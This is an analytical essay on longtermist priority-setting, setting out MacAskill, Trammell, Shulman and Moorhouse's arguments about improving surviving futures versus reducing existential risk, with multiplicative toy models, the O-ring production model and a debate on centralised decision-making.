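The narrow-target argument bears on the second column. In the toy model with five uniform scores, for example, the average future is worth about 5 percent as much as one at the 99.99th percentile. Someone who thinks most surviving futures are close to the best will see much less to gain from improving them.

Multiplying the two averages also assumes that survival and the quality of the future are independent. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which they aren't. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent of the best, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. The average risk is still 20 percent and the average value 10 percent. But when someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth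 only 1.9 percent on average. Removing all the risk would therefore raise expected value by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of the 2 points found by multiplying the averages.

### Large problems that may be hard to solve

These figures measure how much value is at stake, but not how much a given amount of work would achieve. Nobody can make survival certain or guarantee a best feasible future, and a large problem may be a poor one to work on if effort barely reduces it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view.

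He and Trammell guess that work on improving the futures in which humanity survives is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of star systems need governments to agree. Many of these questions will also arise late in a period of rapid AI progress, when early work may be irrelevant and AI systems can do much of the research.

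They also guess that the problem is 10 to 100 times more neglected. Using the value the US government places on preventing a death, they calculate that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Few people would pay anything to ensure that distant galaxies go to their best use. This neglect leaves more useful work undone, but they admit it may also make the work harder, because the public has to start caring about something new.

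They conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. Since they estimate the difference in scale at about 100 times, their central guesses imply that extra effort to improve surviving futures is about 100 times as valuable as extra work on survival. Yet they claim only that it is at least comparable in value. This caution is sensible, because multiplying the extremes of their ranges gives anything from 0.2 to nearly 100,000 times. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that improving good futures is the better use of extra effort.

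MacAskill and Trammell are most encouraged by the recent history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. A decade ago both areas seemed intractable, and they were sceptical themselves, but people can now work for or donate to dozens of organisations in these areas. However, two fields are a small sample, and fields that grew are easier to remember than attempts that failed.

### Improving one factor or all of them

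The survival calculation multiplies the chance of survival by the value of surviving futures. If the chance is 80 percent and the value is 10 percent, raising the chance by one point adds 0.1 points of expected value, while raising the value by one point adds 0.8.

With more factors, the gain from raising one score is the increase times the product of all the other scores, so raising the lowest score gains the most per point. In the earlier example of six scores with a product of 0.021, raising the lowest score from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 0.007 to the product, while raising the 0.94 to 0.95 adds only 0.0002. If the scores are uncertain but independent, the same rule applies to their averages.

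But raising a score by a point may take more effort for some factors than for others. If raising any score by 5 percent of its current level takes the same effort, every factor is an equally good choice, because each of these improvements raises the product by 5 percent. The weakest factor is clearly the best place to work only if gaining a point there takes no more effort than gaining one elsewhere. A score of 0.03 might be that low because nobody has tried to improve it, or because people have tried and failed.

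In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that it is better to spread a fixed amount of improvement over all the factors than to concentrate it on one or a few. Suppose that five independent factors each average 0.5, so the expected value is 0.031, and we can add a total of 0.25 to the averages. Raising every average to 0.55 increases the expected value to 0.050, while raising one to 0.75 increases it to 0.047. This advantage is small, and concentrating would be better if spreading wasted more than about 16 percent of the effort, say because five projects need five offices and five sets of experts.

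MacAskill's claim also depends on the factors starting equal. If one averages 0.1 and the other four average 0.8, the expected value is 0.041. Spreading the 0.25 points evenly raises it to 0.078, but putting them all into the weak factor raises it to 0.143. In general, the best plan is to raise the lowest average until it reaches the next lowest, then raise those two together, and so on.

The model better supports another of his conclusions, that anything that improves many factors at once is especially valuable. Making one factor 10 percent better raises the expected value by 10 percent, but making all five 10 percent better raises it by 61 percent. He suggests getting responsible people into key positions during the development of advanced AI, since their decisions would affect many issues.

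### Good workers beside good workers

Economists use the same mathematics to describe production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models a product that takes several tasks to make, where a mistake in any one can destroy most of its value. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, a kind of seal, malfunctioned in the cold.

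In Kremer's model, a worker's skill is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after she has done her task. A skill of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always reduces its value by 5 percent. Workers make mistakes independently, so expected output is proportional to their skills multiplied together. The model also doesn't let a firm replace one highly skilled worker with two less skilled ones.

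Suppose four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and each product takes two of them. Pairing the good workers together gives a total expected output of 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06. Mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45, or 0.90. A firm that already has good workers gains the most from another one and will pay the most for her, so workers of similar skill end up together. Kremer thinks this may help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and why small differences in skill could lead to large differences in income between countries, though he accepts that such facts may have several causes. More recently, according to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), economists have used similar models to argue that weak links can limit the productivity gains from AI.

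None of this is evidence that the value of a future is a product. A firm can also scrap a faulty car and build another. But in Kremer's model, a repair is worth most where everything else already works. Raising one factor from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.4 to the value of the future if the other factors multiply to 0.8, but only 0.005 if they multiply to 0.01. So within a given future, it is best to improve the weakest factor, but doing so adds the most value in futures with no other weak factors.

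### If one repair still leaves a failure

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, raised this objection in August 2025, in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* If value is the product of many factors, the future will probably be worth very little. Any single improvement may then add little, even though there seems to be a great deal to gain, because people will still get many other factors wrong. Multiplying the future's value by ten might only move it from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best future's value.

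Shulman thinks worlds where things tend to go right together matter far more than worlds where they don't. Better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth might lead a society to get one issue after another right. It would then be very valuable to prevent a disaster that stopped this, such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

The product model can show when he is right. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent. In one in ten surviving futures, everything goes right and the value is 1. In the rest, the value is the product of n independent uniform scores. The table compares the gain from perfecting one of those factors with the gain from making survival certain.

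| Factors in fragile futures (n) | Gain from perfecting one factor | Gain from making survival certain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.0% |

With three factors, perfecting one adds clearly more value than making survival certain. With five, the two add about the same. With ten or more, making survival certain adds much more, because nearly all the value comes from futures where every factor goes right. If there were no such futures, perfecting one factor would add four times as much value as making survival certain, however many factors there were. Shulman's objection therefore depends on a reasonable chance that all the factors go right together, but a one-in-ten chance is more than enough when there are many factors.

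MacAskill replies that he agrees with Shulman if there are a hundred factors, but he thinks five might be different. He suggests that the best opportunities may lie where value is the product of only a few factors. Even with five, though, fully fixing one doesn't achieve much by itself. In the toy model, it doubles the average value to 0.063, but more than 99 percent of futures still have a value below 0.5.

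He adds that people could try to make a difference in worlds where society has got every factor right except one, or could improve all the factors together. The first suggestion would require a way to identify those worlds, or a problem that is likely to remain after the others are solved. The second fits Shulman's objection well, because better reasoning and bargaining would improve all the factors.

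MacAskill's last point is that whether he accepts Shulman's argument depends on why success is easy. He accepts it if the reason is that people would converge on the right values. But success might also seem easy because an easygoing moral view is correct, so that many futures count as close to the best. The argument then compares amounts of value across different moral theories. Both theories give their best feasible future a value of 1, but MacAskill says this is only notation, and treating the two as equally important would be a big mistake.

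Suppose someone finds an easygoing and a fussy view equally plausible. One project would raise the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.9 on the easygoing view and do nothing on the fussy one. Another would raise it from 0.01 to 0.02 on the fussy view and do nothing on the easygoing one. If a unit of value means the same on both views, the first project is 40 times better. If a unit on the fussy view is worth 100 units on the easygoing view, the second project is better. The choice therefore depends on how the units compare, which the product model can't determine.

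### One decision-maker or many

MacAskill concludes that it might be better for one decision-maker to make all the most important decisions, even if she did somewhat worse on each than many separate decision-makers would. He calls this counterintuitive. His reason is that the average value of the future rises when its scores are correlated, even if no single score improves. One decision-maker would have some chance of getting everything right, whereas many would almost certainly get some things right and others wrong.

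In the toy model, a ruler could average far lower on each factor than five independent scores do and still produce the same expected value. Suppose she gets the same score on all five factors, for example a uniform random number between 0 and 1 raised to the power 6.2. Her score then averages only 0.14, but the expected value of the future is 0.031, the same as with five independent scores that average 0.5. About 2 percent of the futures under such rulers have a value above 0.5, compared with 0.075 percent under independence. But half of them have a value below a billionth, so almost all of the possible value is lost.

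MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but says it needs care and more investigation, "given the terrible track record to date of centralised power". The argument also conflicts with most of his other proposals, which would spread power more widely.

That track record matters partly because the toy model leaves out futures worse than extinction. With perfectly correlated uniform scores, the average value for five factors is 0.167. The advantage over independent scores would disappear if nearly 12 percent of rulers instead created futures with a value of −1 and divided power never did. If bad outcomes count four times as heavily, as at the lower end of MacAskill's range, about 3 percent of rulers would be enough.

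Giving one person all the decisions doesn't guarantee that those decisions will be correlated. A ruler might care deeply about human freedom and not at all about digital beings, like the robot with an incomplete goal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Decisions go well together when they come from the same good source, such as sound methods of moral reflection, and many people can use those methods without handing power to anyone.

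MacAskill also warns people who conclude that they themselves should have the power. They might lack the will to resist temptation, surround themselves with people who never disagree, or come to want different things. They may even be wrong about their present motives, since evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then used it for themselves. Others also tend to distrust anyone who seeks power, which makes it harder to build a coalition. He doesn't think all influence is suspect, since the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building theirs. But he prefers methods that work better for people who are right, such as public argument.

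*Convergence and Compromise* also considers whether you should gather as much power as possible if the target is narrow and other people will never come to share your values. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who increases her share of the world's power a hundredfold, starting from a billionth. She would raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If people's values do tend to converge, survival has a probability of 80 percent, and surviving futures are worth 10 percent, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. They think she could do more than that over a lifetime.

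At that rate, twenty thousand people could remove the entire 20 percent risk. Their claim is therefore plausible for someone who works on a neglected part of the problem, but not for most people. They also admit that it is debatable whether to care more about worlds with convergence for reasons other than how much one can achieve there.

### Aiming for the island or improving the ship

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to put questions to Moorhouse. One reader, a doctoral student in philosophy who studies moral progress, accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but doubted that anyone should aim for them. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and wanted to improve the ship so that it would reliably move towards better ones. He argued that, by the series' own account,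 people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it too, while those who improve the ship will at least have made things better along the way.

Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy is misleading in some respects. Things can go well or badly on the ship before it reaches the island or after it misses it. Futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures, and the value of the voyage might depend on the route.

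Moorhouse then separates two worries. One is that the plan most likely to produce a great future could have a lower expected value than other plans. If a best feasible future is worth 1, a plan with a 2 percent chance of one and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.02. A plan that guarantees a future worth 0.05 is better, though it has no chance of a great one. He finds this worry fairly plausible, and gives concentrating power and hoping for the best as an example of a plan that could do harm. He doesn't think people should always maximise the chance of a great future, but he considers it a useful heuristic to ask whether an action makes one more likely, because the answer is often a good guide to the action's expected value.

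He compares this heuristic to "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that following only maxipok would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. The case for aiming only for great futures depends on a similar division. A conjunctive standard creates that division by definition, but in the product model a future worth 0.05 is five times as good as one worth 0.01. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objects that Bostrom offered his principle only as a rule of thumb. Moorhouse's heuristic should also be read as a rule of thumb.

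The other worry is that a gamble on a great future might have the highest expected value and still be wrong, because the chance of success is so small. Moorhouse is also sympathetic to this worry. He and MacAskill don't claim that the right action is always the one with the highest expected value.

MacAskill hopes that people who aim for great futures and people who want steady improvements will support similar policies, and he notes that both groups see concentrated power as bad. His own priority is also closer to improving the ship than the island analogy suggests. He wants society to reach *viatopia*, a state from which it can guide itself to a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future is like. In that state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection.

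The student replied that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome, a problem Gerald Gaus raises in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. This can't happen in the toy model, where raising any score never makes the future worse, but it can happen on the total view. If most lives in a society are miserable and nobody can quickly improve them, a smaller population would be better for now, even though the best feasible future contains a vast number of happy people.
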